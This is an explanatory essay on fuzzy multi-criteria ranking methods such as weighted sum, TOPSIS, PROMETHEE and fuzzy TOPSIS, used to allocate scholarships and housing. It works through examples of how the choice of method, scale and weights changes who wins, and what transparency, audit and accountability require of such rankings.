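# Fuzzy Multi-Criteria Rankings of Applicants: Audit, Explanation and Human Accountability

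## What is a fuzzy multi-criteria ranking, and what would it mean to answer for one?

A fuzzy multi-criteria ranking is a list of options ordered by a formula that combines their scores on several criteria, where some of the scores begin as words, such as "good" or "fairly important". It belongs to a family of methods called multi-criteria decision making. Researchers have built such rankings to award scholarships and choose staff, among many other uses.

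Suppose a committee has two scholarships to give and four applicants, and it cares about their grades, their family income and how they came across at interview. Four applicants are enough to show the difficulty, though real committees may have hundreds.

| Applicant | Grade average (out of 100) | Family income per month | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92 | 3,000 | good |
| Bilal | 78 | 1,200 | very good |
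| Clara | 85 | 2,400 | fair |
| Dmitri | 70 | 900 | good |

This table is a decision matrix, with one row per applicant and one column per criterion. Grades and interviews are benefit criteria, on which more is better. Family income is a cost criterion, on which less is better, because the committee wants to help poorer students. In any pair of applicants, each beats the other on at least one criterion. The committee therefore can't rank them from the table alone, and has to decide how far a better result on one criterion makes up for a worse result on another.

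The formula needs that answer in numbers. Normalisation puts grades, incomes and interview ratings on a common scale, usually from 0 to 1. Say the committee scores grades from 0 (for a grade of 50) to 1 (for 100), scores income from 0 (for 4,000) to 1 (for no income), and gives a fair, good or very good interview 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A weight then sets how much each criterion counts. With weights of 0.4 for grades, 0.4 for income and 0.2 for the interview, multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives Bilal 0.70, Dmitri 0.62, Ana 0.59 and Clara 0.54. A cut-off turns this ranking into an allocation. There are two scholarships, so it falls after the second name, and Bilal and Dmitri get the money. If the weights change to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, Ana comes first, Bilal second and Dmitri last, although nothing in his file has changed.

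Arslantaş, Gümüş and Özder (2023), in *Scholarship recipient selection for higher education with AHP, SAW and TOPSIS*, studied a real case at a branch of a charity in Turkey, which had 335 applicants for 23 scholarships. They used eight criteria, including grades, family income, the number of students in the household and whether the applicant's parents were alive and together. They used ordinary numbers rather than fuzzy ones, but the case raises the same questions about responsibility as a fuzzy ranking would.

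### A ranking is not a pass mark

A cut-off in a ranked list differs from a pass mark, though the two look alike. Roth (1993), an economist reviewing Jon Elster's book *Local Justice*, reports Elster's distinction between them. In "selection", an institution ranks people and gives out a scarce good from the top down until none is left. In "admission", it compares each person with a threshold and gives the good to everyone who passes, as with the right to vote.

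A ranking fixes the number of winners, so the standard for winning depends on who else applies. Under the first set of weights, Dmitri is second with 0.62 and would receive one of the two scholarships. If a fifth student applies on the last day and scores 0.65, Dmitri gets nothing, although his grades, income, interview and score haven't changed. With a pass mark of 0.60, the standard would have stayed the same, but Bilal, Dmitri and the newcomer would all have passed, and the committee would have had to find a third scholarship.

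University admissions often combine an eligibility test with a ranking. *Who may enter?*, by Cohodes, Sandsør and Skjelbred, separates the question of who is eligible to apply from who gets in when eligible applicants outnumber the seats. In Sweden, selection begins only when there are more applicants than places, according to *Selection criteria*, a page from the national higher education authority, UKÄ. Universities then divide applicants into groups and rank them within each group on merits such as school grades. The Swedish information site Studera.nu tells applicants that nobody can predict whether they will get an offer, because that depends on how many others apply and how good their merit ratings are. It suggests looking up previous years' figures.

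An applicant's score, as well as their rank, can depend on who else applies. In one of the two methods that Arslantaş and colleagues applied, each applicant's grade score is their grade divided by the highest grade in the pool, so a newcomer with a new highest grade lowers everyone else's score. Applicants, or people acting for them, also respond to the rules. Roth describes how American transplant programmes gave patients points partly for time spent on the waiting list, and how doctors began to list fetuses so that they would build up time. This changed the pool, and so changed who received organs under the same rule.

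This makes the decision awkward to explain. If a student misses a pass mark, the explanation can be entirely about her, but if she misses a cut-off, it is partly about other applicants, and she can't check it without information from their files.

### What "fuzzy" means

An interviewer who writes "good" is making a judgement, and no sharp line separates good interviews from fair ones. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) proposed a way to handle such classes, including "the class of tall men". An object is either in or out of an ordinary set, but in a fuzzy set it has a grade of membership, a number from 0 to 1. For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested that 5 might belong to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2, 100 to degree 0.95 and 500 completely. He called such a specification "precise, albeit subjective". The grades are exact enough to calculate with, but somebody picked them,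 and another person could reasonably have picked others.

In a fuzzy ranking, assessors rate applicants in words, and a table converts each word into a fuzzy number. "Good" might become a triangular fuzzy number, which has a lowest, a most typical and a highest value, say 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale. The committee can express the weights in words too. But it still has to choose who receives, say, two scholarships, so a rule must reduce each fuzzy result to one ordinary number. This step, called defuzzification, removes the vagueness of the assessors' ratings before any money is awarded.

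A grade of membership describes how far something fits a category, but people mistake it for a probability because the two look alike. Saying that an interview was good to degree 0.7 doesn't mean there is a 70% chance it was good. The assessor saw the whole interview, and no further fact will settle the matter. Zadeh traced this kind of imprecision to the lack of sharp criteria for membership rather than to random variables, and described fuzzy sets as "completely nonstatistical in nature". Probability suits questions such as whether an applicant will graduate, where the event is well defined and the committee doesn't yet know the answer.

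Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry explains that the truth-value of a compound statement depends only on the truth-values of its parts. The original rule for "and" takes the smaller value, so if "her grades are high" and "her family is poor" are each true to degree 0.5, then "her grades are high and her family is poor" is also true to degree 0.5. An earlier version of the entry points out that probabilities don't combine this way. Two events with a probability of 0.5 each may occur together half the time, or never, depending on how they are related.

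### Where the methods came from

Fuzzy methods and multi-criteria ranking methods have separate histories. *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (Bellman and Zadeh, 1970) applied fuzzy sets, which Zadeh had introduced in 1965, to decisions whose goals or constraints have no sharp boundary, such as a requirement that a cost not be "substantially higher" than some figure. Zadeh (1973) then introduced "linguistic" variables, which take words as values instead of or alongside numbers. Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s, which derives weights from judgements about pairs of criteria. In 1981 Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon published TOPSIS, which ranks options by their distance from an ideal case and from a worst case. *Extensions of the TOPSIS for group decision-making under fuzzy environment* (Chen, 2000) adapted TOPSIS to use triangular fuzzy numbers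 in place of numerical ratings and weights. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) has separate entries for 14 fuzzy techniques for setting weights, 19 for scoring and 7 for measuring distance from a reference point. That gives 364 possible pairings of a weighting technique with one that ranks, so "we used a fuzzy method" leaves open which techniques were chosen and by whom.

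### Seeing, checking, justifying and answering

Arslantaş and colleagues expected their model to make selection more transparent, on the ground that it is a scientific method. Publishing a formula does make something visible. But people tend to hear several other promises in the word, and it helps to keep four ideas apart:

- Transparency means that people can see the rule.
- Audit means that someone other than its makers can check it.
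- Justification means that there are reasons which make the rule acceptable.
- Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has a duty to explain and defend the decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences.

Most recent writing on these ideas concerns algorithms and AI in government, and it distinguishes between them in different ways. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) reports that the European Union's expert group on AI counted auditability as part of accountability, along with redress for people whom a system has harmed. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) notes that social scientists use "accountability" to mean an ordinary person's ability to hold an institution responsible, while engineers use it to mean a system's capacity to trace and justify its outputs and to assign responsibility for them. The social scientists' meaning is the useful one for a scholarship formula,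 because a spreadsheet can store a trace but can't be held responsible for the result.

The charity's case does well on transparency. The published study gives the eight weights, the direction of each criterion and the points for each family situation and field of study. Whether that helps anyone depends on the reader. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) cites the public administration scholar Albert Meijer, who says openness can help to hold an institution to account, provided that some person or body is equipped to work through what it publishes. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) cites Ananny and Crawford on a similar point, that disclosure isn't enough on its own, partly because somebody has to understand what is disclosed.

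A patient reader can carry out a small audit. The study compares the top 23 students under TOPSIS with the top 23 under a weighted sum. The text first gives the overlap as twelve students and later as ten, but the printed lists have nine in common. Student 82 also appears twice in the TOPSIS list, in first place and in twenty-third. The rule is public, but an outsider can't rerun it for a full audit because the printed decision matrix shows data for only nine of the 335 applicants.

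Designers can also make a system auditable while keeping it closed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a cryptographic audit trail for the evaluation of grant applications. According to the paper, such a trail doesn't show that the evaluation was free of discrimination, which depends partly on the design of the rubric evaluators use to award points. An auditor can confirm that a committee applied its rubric faithfully to every applicant even if the rubric is badly designed.

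*Record Sufficiency* (2026), drawing on work by Tajouri and colleagues, distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. The study reports that the charity's board gave an applicant 5 points if the father had died and 6 if the mother had, but gives no reason why a mother's death should count for more. Its stated reason for treating parental status as a benefit criterion is that students with high scores have an advantage, which is circular.

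Other choices in the same study do come with reasons, which readers can dispute. For example, being further along in a degree counts against an applicant because the charity wants to support its students for as many years as possible.

The treatment of family income is a harder case because the reason for it is sound but the scores don't follow from that reason. The study scores lower incomes higher because richer families need help less. Its weighted-sum version divides the lowest income in the pool by the applicant's own. At least two applicants had a recorded family income of zero, and the printed figures imply that the study replaced zero with about 0.1, presumably to make the division work. An applicant with no family income therefore scores 1 on this criterion, while one whose family has 1,200 a month scores 0.00008 and one whose family has 6,700 scores 0.00001. After weighting, the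 difference between the last two is far too small to matter, although one family has more than five times the income of the other. The study prints every step of the calculation but has no justification for treating those two applicants alike, since its stated reason is that richer families need help less.

People may also disagree about what counts as a justification. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) observes that decision makers and the people they decide about may find different reasons useful. For example, a board might be content to say that the weights passed a consistency test, but a student whose father has died would probably want a different reason.

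Even a well-justified rule needs someone to answer for it. In the Turkish case, the study averaged nine experts' comparisons of the criteria before deriving the weights, so the 0.230 weight for grades may not match any one expert's opinion. A student who thinks it is too high needs to know whether to raise that with the experts, the charity's board or the researchers who chose the method. *Record Sufficiency* states the minimum condition that a rule, input or authority must be recorded before anyone can contest it. It adds that a good record doesn't by itself create a right to contest or a procedure for doing so.

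The charity's board members also interview applicants before they settle the final list. Arslantaş and colleagues left the interviews out of the model because members judge them by their own experience and expectations. A student in tenth place could lose the scholarship at the interview stage, and no one could tell why from the published weights.

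## How does a formula turn applications into a ranked list?

The calculation is easier to follow with a smaller example than the four scholarship applicants. Three students compete for two awards, and the committee considers each student's grade average, on a scale from 0 to 4, and monthly family income in thousands, which is a cost criterion.

| Applicant | Grade average (weight 0.6) | Monthly family income, thousands (weight 0.4) |
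|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 6 |
| B | 3.7 | 4 |
| C | 3.0 | 2 |

Applicant A has the best grades and the richest family, C has the worst grades and the poorest family, and B is in between on both. The committee has already fixed the weights, but there are several formulas for combining the two criteria, and they don't all give the same ranking.

### The weighted sum

Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, call the weighted sum the earliest of these methods and probably the most widely used. If r₁, r₂ and so on are an applicant's normalised scores, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, which add up to 1, then:

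score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose the committee uses fixed scaling. It divides each grade average by 4, and it scores income as 1 minus income/10, so that a family with nothing scores 1 and a family with 10 thousand a month scores 0. The results are:

- A: 0.6 × 0.975 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.585 + 0.160 = 0.745
- B: 0.6 × 0.925 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.555 + 0.240 = 0.795
- C: 0.6 × 0.750 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.450 + 0.320 = 0.770

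B comes first and C second, so they get the awards. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, consider it an advantage of this method that people can see how much each criterion contributes to the total. A, for example, can see that grades contributed 0.585 and family income only 0.160.

The formula also sets a trade-off rate between grades and income, which the committee may never have stated. Each grade point adds 0.6/4 = 0.15 to the score, and each thousand less in monthly family income adds 0.4/10 = 0.04. A thousand less in income therefore makes up for about 0.27 of a grade point. B's family income is two thousand lower than A's, which makes up for 0.53 of a grade point. B's grades are only 0.2 lower, so B ranks above A. C's family income is two thousand lower than B's, but C's grades are 0.7 lower, so C ranks below B. I doubt all the committee members would have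 chosen 0.27 if asked directly for this rate.

The method assumes what Triantaphyllou and colleagues call additive utility, meaning that an applicant's total value is the sum of the weighted parts. They warn that summing criteria with different units is like "adding apples and oranges". Normalisation removes the units, but somebody still has to decide how much each criterion is worth relative to the others. Additivity also means that a high grade adds the same amount whatever the student's circumstances. A committee that thinks a 3.7 is more impressive from a student from a poor family can't express that view by changing the weights.

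### TOPSIS

TOPSIS starts from the same table and the same weights, but it scores applicants by distance. Hwang and Yoon's original version has five steps.

1. **Normalise.** Divide each value by the square root of the sum of the squares in its column. This is called vector normalisation. For grades the divisor is √(3.9² + 3.7² + 3.0²) = 6.156, and for income it is √(6² + 4² + 2²) = 7.483.
2. **Weight.** Multiply the normalised grades by 0.6 and the normalised incomes by 0.4.
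3. **Find the ideal and the worst case.** The ideal combines the best value in each column (for income, the lowest), and the worst case combines the worst.
4. **Measure two distances.** Find each applicant's straight-line distance from the ideal (d⁺) and from the worst case (d⁻). With two criteria, this is Pythagoras' theorem.
5. **Calculate the closeness coefficient**, d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻), and rank the applicants from highest to lowest.

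| Applicant | Weighted grade | Weighted income | Distance from ideal | Distance from worst case | Closeness coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.380 | 0.321 | 0.214 | 0.088 | 0.291 |
| B | 0.361 | 0.214 | 0.109 | 0.127 | 0.539 |
| C | 0.292 | 0.107 | 0.088 | 0.214 | 0.709 |

The ideal here is an imaginary student with A's grades and C's family income, at (0.380, 0.107). The worst case has C's grades and A's family income, at (0.292, 0.321). C differs from the ideal only in grades, by 0.088, and A differs only in income, by 0.214.

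C now comes first and B second, although neither the data nor the weights have changed. In this example, the switch comes from the change of scale, not from the use of distances. B and C still get the two awards, so the choice of method makes no difference to A. It would matter to B and C if there were only one award, or if the first were worth more than the second.

The formula takes both the ideal and the worst case from the pool of applicants. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, object that such reference points may have little to do with what the decision maker needs. In the example, 3.9 is the ideal grade only because A applied. The committee never chose 3.9 as its ideal or 3.0 as its worst case.

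A small slip in the same paper would change the winners. Its formula for the closeness coefficient puts the distance from the ideal in the numerator, where the distance from the worst case should be, and its next step ranks higher scores first. A committee that copied this formula would get 0.709 for A, 0.461 for B and 0.291 for C, and would give the awards to A and B. The committee could quickly catch the error by scoring an applicant who matches the ideal on every criterion, who should get 1 but would get 0.

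### What a strong score can make up for

Under the weighted sum, a student can make up for any weakness with enough strength elsewhere, which is called compensation. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) divides scoring rules into three classes by how much compensation they allow. The paper is about the wellbeing of countries, but the arithmetic is the same for students.

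A rule is fully compensatory if the trade-off rate between criteria never changes. The weighted sum meets this condition, since a thousand in income counts as much as 0.27 of a grade point for every applicant. With equal weights, a student who scores 0.5 on both criteria ties with one who scores 1 on one and 0 on the other.

A rule is partially compensatory if making up for a weakness gets harder as the weakness gets worse. One example is the weighted product, which raises each normalised score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With the fixed scaling used above, it gives B 0.778, C 0.770 and A 0.683. A drops the most from the weighted sum because A's scores of 0.975 and 0.4 are the most uneven. A score of zero on any weighted criterion makes the product zero, which might be a sensible veto or an unintended result of where the committee set the bottom of the scale.

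A rule is non-compensatory if no other score can lift an applicant above the limit set by their weakest one. The simplest such rule ranks students by their lowest normalised score and ignores the weights. C then comes first with 0.75, followed by B with 0.6 and A with 0.4.

TOPSIS also allows compensation, but less obviously. *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (2023) shows that the score depends on both the average of an applicant's scores and their spread. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, with the ideal at 1 and the worst case at 0 on both. A student with 0.7 and 0.7 gets a closeness coefficient of 0.70, while one with 1.0 and 0.4 gets only 0.64, although their averages are equal. Below an average of one half, the effect reverses: a student with 0.3 and 0.3 gets 0.30, while one with 0.6 and 0 gets 0.36. So TOPSIS rewards balance among strong applicants and imbalance among weak ones. A committee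 could probably defend rewarding balance, but it would need a separate reason for rewarding imbalance, beyond the way the distances are calculated.

Minimum requirements are the crudest way to limit compensation. If the committee requires a grade average of at least 3.2, C is excluded, however poor the family, and the awards go to A and B. If it instead sets an income ceiling of 5 thousand, A is excluded, however good the grades. In setting either rule, the committee judges that some shortfalls should disqualify an applicant, whereas using the weighted sum means accepting that strengths elsewhere can make up for any shortfall.

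Committees can also combine the two. *Students' accommodation allocation* (Rasoanaivo and Zaraté, 2024) presents a prototype for a university with more housing applicants than rooms. Students first had to meet conditions on age, year of school-leaving exam, enrolment, exam results, nationality and employment. Among first-year applicants, 26 of 35 in computer science and 78 of 101 in law met them. The system then ranked these students on five social criteria: disability, loss of a parent, whether a parent worked at the university, number of dependent children, and distance from home. A disabled orphan with a job would therefore be excluded before the system considered disability or the loss of a parent.

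The order of the steps also matters. Costa and colleagues remove applicants who miss a minimum before normalising the scores, so that someone who can't win doesn't affect the scale for everyone else. A minimum also has to exclude applicants, not just lower their scores. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that if a committee gives a student zero for missing a threshold and then takes a weighted sum, the student's other scores can still make up for the zero.

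### Comparing applicants in pairs

Outranking methods compare applicants two at a time and measure how strong the case is for putting one above the other, rather than starting with a total for each applicant. PROMETHEE, which dates from 1982, is a well-known example.

For each pair and each criterion, a preference function turns the difference between the two applicants into a number from 0 (no preference) to 1 (full preference). PROMETHEE multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds them up. An applicant's outflow is the average preference for them over the others, and their inflow is the average preference for the others over them. Their net flow is the outflow minus the inflow.

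With the simplest preference function, any advantage counts as full preference. A scores 0.6 against B for better grades, and B scores 0.4 against A for lower family income. The other pairs are scored the same way. The net flows are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, so A and B get the awards.

The same table and weights produce a different pair of winners because this preference function ignores the size of a difference. A's lead of 0.2 over B on grades counts as much as a lead of 2 would, and A would still come first if the family earned 9 thousand a month instead of 6. With only two criteria, the heavier one also determines the order of every pair, so income has no influence. More criteria would reduce this effect, but Rasoanaivo and Zaraté used the same preference function for all five of theirs.

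A committee can make the size of a difference count again by setting thresholds. *Dealing with Interaction Between Bipolar Multiple Criteria Preferences in PROMETHEE Methods* (2012) describes an indifference threshold, the largest difference the decision maker is willing to ignore, and a preference threshold, the smallest difference that counts in full. If the committee ignores grade differences of up to 0.25 and counts larger ones in full, A's lead over B disappears, and the net flows become 0.3 for B, −0.1 for A and −0.2 for C.

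A still gets the second award, but the case for A over C is now weaker than the ranking makes it look. C has a higher outflow than A (0.4 against 0.3), which favours C, but also a higher inflow (0.6 against 0.4), which favours A. One version of the method, PROMETHEE I, would leave A and C unranked relative to each other because the two flows favour different applicants. PROMETHEE II uses only the net flow, which always gives a complete list. A committee with a second award to give needs the complete list, but it should know that the net flow hides the conflict between the two flows.

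Outranking methods differ in whether advantages can offset strong drawbacks, although people often describe them all as non-compensatory, as Fujita and Smarandache do. Versions of ELECTRE, another outranking family, prevent such offsetting if they include a veto. If the committee set a veto at 3 thousand of income, A could not outrank C, whose family has 4 thousand less. PROMETHEE has no veto, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues class it as partially compensatory. A committee that chose PROMETHEE to keep one very low or very high score from deciding a student's rank would have to check whether its preference functions do that.

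### The decision-making paradox

B came first under the weighted sum, C under TOPSIS and A under the simplest form of PROMETHEE. The winner also depends on the method in a worked example by Triantaphyllou and colleagues, which applies the weighted sum and the weighted product to three options. The first option wins under the weighted product. The reported weighted-sum scores are 21.5, 22 and 20, which put the second option first. However, the third score should be 22 according to their own data, so the option that wins under the weighted product comes last under the weighted sum.

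Larger comparisons show the same thing, though not always so dramatically. Wang and Rangaiah ran six methods on one table, and five ranked the same option first. The sixth used only each option's rank on each criterion. In a companion chapter on methods that use reference points, Wang and Rangaiah (2025) ran nine methods on another table. Four, including TOPSIS, ranked one option first, four ranked another first, and the ninth ranked a third first. Not all of that disagreement comes from how the methods combine weighted scores, since one of the nine, in the form they used, ignores the weights.

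In *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Multi-Dimensional Decision-Making Methods*, Triantaphyllou and Mann (1989) tried to find the best of four methods, including the weighted sum and the weighted product, by running them on randomly generated problems. They tested whether each method still gave accurate answers when all the criteria shared one unit, and whether its winner stayed the same when they replaced a losing option with a worse one. But choosing a method on two tests is itself a multi-criteria decision, so it requires a method, and they had no neutral one to use. They called this the decision-making paradox and reported that they had not resolved it.

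This would be easier to accept if there were a right answer to check against. Some rankings can at least be compared with an established benchmark. *A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods* (Nguyen, Pham and Vu, 2025) ranked 30 Vietnamese banks with four methods and compared the results with CAMELS, an established system for rating banks. Two of the methods matched it almost perfectly, with rank correlations above 0.99. But CAMELS is itself a rating based on the same six criteria, so a close match shows that a method reproduces CAMELS, not that it finds the soundest banks. A scholarship committee doesn't have a benchmark like this. It could check later whether B graduated, but that wouldn't show whether B deserved the money more than C, whose family had half the income.

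*Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) argues that distance-based rankings are unstable, because the order can depend on how distance is measured, and favours a linear weighted score because it gives a unique ranking. The criticism of distance is fair, but it makes no difference to the three students, whose order is still C, B, A if we add up the gaps on each criterion instead of using straight-line distance. The argument for the linear score is less convincing as a way out of the paradox, because it assumes that preferences are linear and the trade-off rate is therefore constant. A committee might reasonably reject that assumption.

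The opposite view, which *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) attributes to Figueira and Roy, is that a decision method helps people construct their preferences rather than uncover an order that already exists. This seems right for scholarships. On this view, a committee can tell C why it chose a formula that ranks A higher, but not that the formula revealed A to be more deserving.

Still, some places in a ranking change little from one method to another. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries. One of the methods was a simple average, and 13 of the other 16 produced rankings that correlated with its ranking at 0.88 or higher. One country was in the bottom three under all 17. Two countries with deliberately lopsided profiles moved the most, especially under methods that take their weights from the data. If the same holds for applicants, the choice of method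 matters least for students who are strong or weak on everything, and most for students like A and C.

The housing study supports the same conclusion. Rasoanaivo and Zaraté ranked their 26 computer science students by AHP, the weighted sum and PROMETHEE, with the same criterion weights each time, and only two students had the same rank under all three. A difference in rank matters to a student only if it changes whether they get a room. The printed lists for AHP and PROMETHEE have the same nine students in the first nine places, in a different order. The choice between those two methods would therefore have made no difference if there were nine rooms, but would have decided who got the last room if there were five.

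Wang and Rangaiah recommend trying several methods. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (2018) instead tries to match the method to the features of the problem, such as how far criteria may compensate for each other. Matching has a clear advantage for awards to people, because a committee can decide whether poverty should make up for low grades before it knows which applicants are poor or have low grades. Trying several methods is useful for finding out which applicants' places depend on the method, but it is a risky way to choose one. Rasoanaivo and Zaraté compare the results of three methods and leave the manager of university services to pick one based on that comparison. Picking a method then amounts to picking the students, because a manager who has seen all three lists knows which students each method would house.

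## What do fuzzy numbers add to the calculation?

A committee receives grades and incomes as numbers, but interview results are usually recorded as a word, such as "good". An ordinary ranking assigns "good" a single value, such as the 0.75 used for the first four applicants, while a fuzzy ranking assigns it a range of values and keeps that range for part of the calculation.

### From a word to three numbers

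A triangular fuzzy number can be written (l, m, u), for its lowest, most typical and highest values. Its membership function gives the degree to which any value x fits the word:

- (x − l)/(m − l) if x lies between l and m
- (u − x)/(u − m) if x lies between m and u
- 0 everywhere else

The graph is a triangle that rises to 1 at m. A scale lists one such triangle for each word an assessor may use:

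| Word | Most typical value (m) | Range, from lowest (l) to highest (u) |
|---|---|---|
| Very Low | 0.1 | from 0 to 0.3 |
| Low | 0.3 | from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.5 | from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| High | 0.7 | from 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Very High | 0.9 | from 0.7 to 1 |

On this scale, 0.7 fits "High" completely and 0.6 fits it to degree 0.5. A value of 0.8 fits both "High" and "Very High" to degree 0.5. Neighbouring words therefore overlap, much as they do in speech. Sodhi and Prabhakar (2012), in *A Simplified Description of Fuzzy TOPSIS*, call m the "most probable value", although a grade of membership isn't a probability.

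Adding two fuzzy numbers means adding their lowest, typical and highest values separately. Applying an ordinary weight means multiplying all three values by it. If the weight is fuzzy too, the usual shortcut is to multiply the matching values, although the exact product isn't quite a triangle.

### Fuzzy TOPSIS, step by step

Fuzzy TOPSIS begins by combining the assessors' ratings, and there are two common ways to do it. Chen's version, as Madi, Garibaldi and Wagner describe it in *A comparison between two types of Fuzzy TOPSIS Method*, represents each rating as three numbers and averages each number across the panel. Suppose three assessors all rate one applicant High, but rate another Very High, High and Medium. The first applicant gets (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) and the second gets (0.5, 0.7, 0.867). The second range is slightly narrower, even though the panel agreed about the first applicant and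 disagreed about the second.

Sodhi and Prabhakar instead take the lowest l, the average m and the highest u, which gives the second applicant (0.3, 0.7, 1). This keeps the disagreement visible. But one harsh assessor can set the bottom of the range for the whole panel, and adding assessors can widen the range but never narrow it.

The next step is normalisation. For a benefit criterion, the formula divides all three parts of each rating by the highest u in the column. For a cost criterion, it divides the lowest l in the column by each applicant's u, m and l in turn. The cost formula fails on the scale above if any applicant gets "Very Low", because the lowest l is then 0. Everyone with a higher rating scores zero, and the calculation for the applicant with the best rating includes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Sodhi and Prabhakar avoid this because their scale runs from 1 to 9.

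The method then multiplies each normalised rating by its weight. Assessors may express weights in the same words, or the weights may come from fuzzy versions of AHP. A "Very High" rating on a criterion of "High" importance becomes (0.35, 0.63, 0.9). This range is 0.55 wide, compared with 0.3 for the rating and 0.4 for the weight.

The last two steps turn the ranges into a score. The distance between two fuzzy numbers is the square root of the average squared gap between their matching parts:

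d = √{[(l₁ − l₂)² + (m₁ − m₂)² + (u₁ − u₂)²] / 3}

The method adds up each applicant's distances from the ideal across all criteria, does the same for the worst case, and calculates the closeness coefficient as before. Chen fixes the ideal at 1 and the worst case at 0 on every criterion, while Sodhi and Prabhakar take both from the applicant pool.

These distances are ordinary numbers, so calculating them removes the fuzziness, although the paper doesn't label any step defuzzification. In Sodhi and Prabhakar's worked example, three assessors rate two options in words on four criteria, and the options score 0.477 and 0.454. Other versions keep the ranges for longer. In *Deciding technosignature search strategies* (2024), which ranks ways of looking for extraterrestrial intelligence, each closeness coefficient is a triangular fuzzy number, and a further rule reduces it to a single number.

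### Two applicants and two winners

That rule can determine who gets an award. Suppose a committee has one scholarship left and compares P and Q on two interview items, with ordinary weights of 0.51 and 0.49.

| Applicant | First item (0.51) | Second item (0.49) | Fuzzy total | Typical value | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Very High | Medium | (0.504, 0.704, 0.853) | 0.704 | 0.687 |
| Q | High | High | (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) | 0.700 | 0.700 |

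P's typical value, for example, is 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.704. P wins by 0.004 if the committee ranks by typical values, but Q wins by 0.013 if it ranks by centroids, (l + m + u)/3 for a triangular fuzzy number. Fuzzy TOPSIS also favours Q, with closeness coefficients of 0.678 for Q and 0.667 for P when the ideal is full marks on each item and the worst case is zero.

The reversal happens because the scale stops at 1. "High" extends 0.2 above its typical value, but "Very High" can extend only 0.1, which pulls its centroid down to 0.867. Measured by centroids, the step from "High" to "Very High" is therefore 0.167, while the step from "Medium" to "High" is 0.2. P gains the smaller step on the first item and loses the larger one on the second.

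With ordinary weights, the centroid of a total is always the weighted sum of the centroids of its words. A committee would therefore get exactly the same ranking from an ordinary weighted sum in which the five words are worth 0.133, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.867. The fuzzy calculation only moves the top and bottom ratings closer to their neighbours. A committee might have good reasons to do that, for instance if it thinks interviewers give the top rating too freely. But it would then want to choose the spacing itself, instead of letting it depend on how the end triangles are cut off at the limits of the scale.

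P's range, from 0.504 to 0.853, lies entirely inside Q's, yet the published list would show Q first and P second, just as it would if Q were far ahead. The widths of the ranges come from the table of words, not from the interviews, so the overlap can't be read as a margin of error that makes the result a tie. "High" is 0.4 wide whether the interviewer spent two hours with the student or five minutes. Still, a scale this coarse gives the committee little ground for ranking one above the other, and the committee could say so and decide the award on some other stated basis.

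Some researchers would leave the uncertainty in the result. *Fuzzy Rankings* (2017) shows how to combine several experts' ordinary rankings into one fuzzy ranking, in which an option can hold more than one place, each to some degree. A committee with one award would still have to choose, but it would know that the choice relied on its own judgment.

### The case for using words

Rating applicants with words such as "High" avoids false precision when the assessor fills in the form. An interviewer who has to give a mark out of 100 must decide between 71 and 73, and probably can't defend the difference. "High" is a less exact claim and closer to how people judge an interview. A panel can also argue about whether a student was "High" or "Very High" without any mathematics.

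A word scale also protects against an error that freely chosen fuzzy numbers allow. In *Fuzzy extensions of PROMETHEE*, Yatsalo, Korobov and colleagues (2021) proved that an option can rank below another even though it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. This can't happen in their models if, for any two possible ratings on a criterion, one is at least as high as the other throughout its range. The words on a standard scale meet this condition, but pooled ratings may not. The lowest-and-highest rule, for example, gives the two applicants above (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7, 1), and neither is higher throughout.

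However, a committee can use the words without the fuzzy numbers. If it prints five words on the form and gives them the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the interviewer has exactly the same task. The triangles add a width to each word, so the case for fuzzy numbers depends on whether those widths carry real information. Saaty and Tran doubt that they do, objecting in *Fuzzifying numerical judgements in AHP* that AHP judgements are "already fuzzy and may not benefit from further fuzzification". Saaty was defending his own method, but the objection applies equally to interview ratings.

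### Who decided what "High" means?

The widths would carry information if somebody had found out what assessors mean by the words. According to Madi and colleagues, Chen chose the values by "intuitive and logical sense", without a complex design process. Their table of Chen's weights has the same five triangles as the scale above but labels them "Low", "Medium Low", "Medium", "Medium High" and "High". An interviewer's "High" therefore has a typical value of 0.9 on Chen's scale and 0.7 on the one above.

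Researchers often borrow scales from earlier studies. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025), a fuzzy TOPSIS study based on experts' ratings, takes its triangular fuzzy numbers from a paper by other researchers. Borrowing makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the new assessors use the words the same way.

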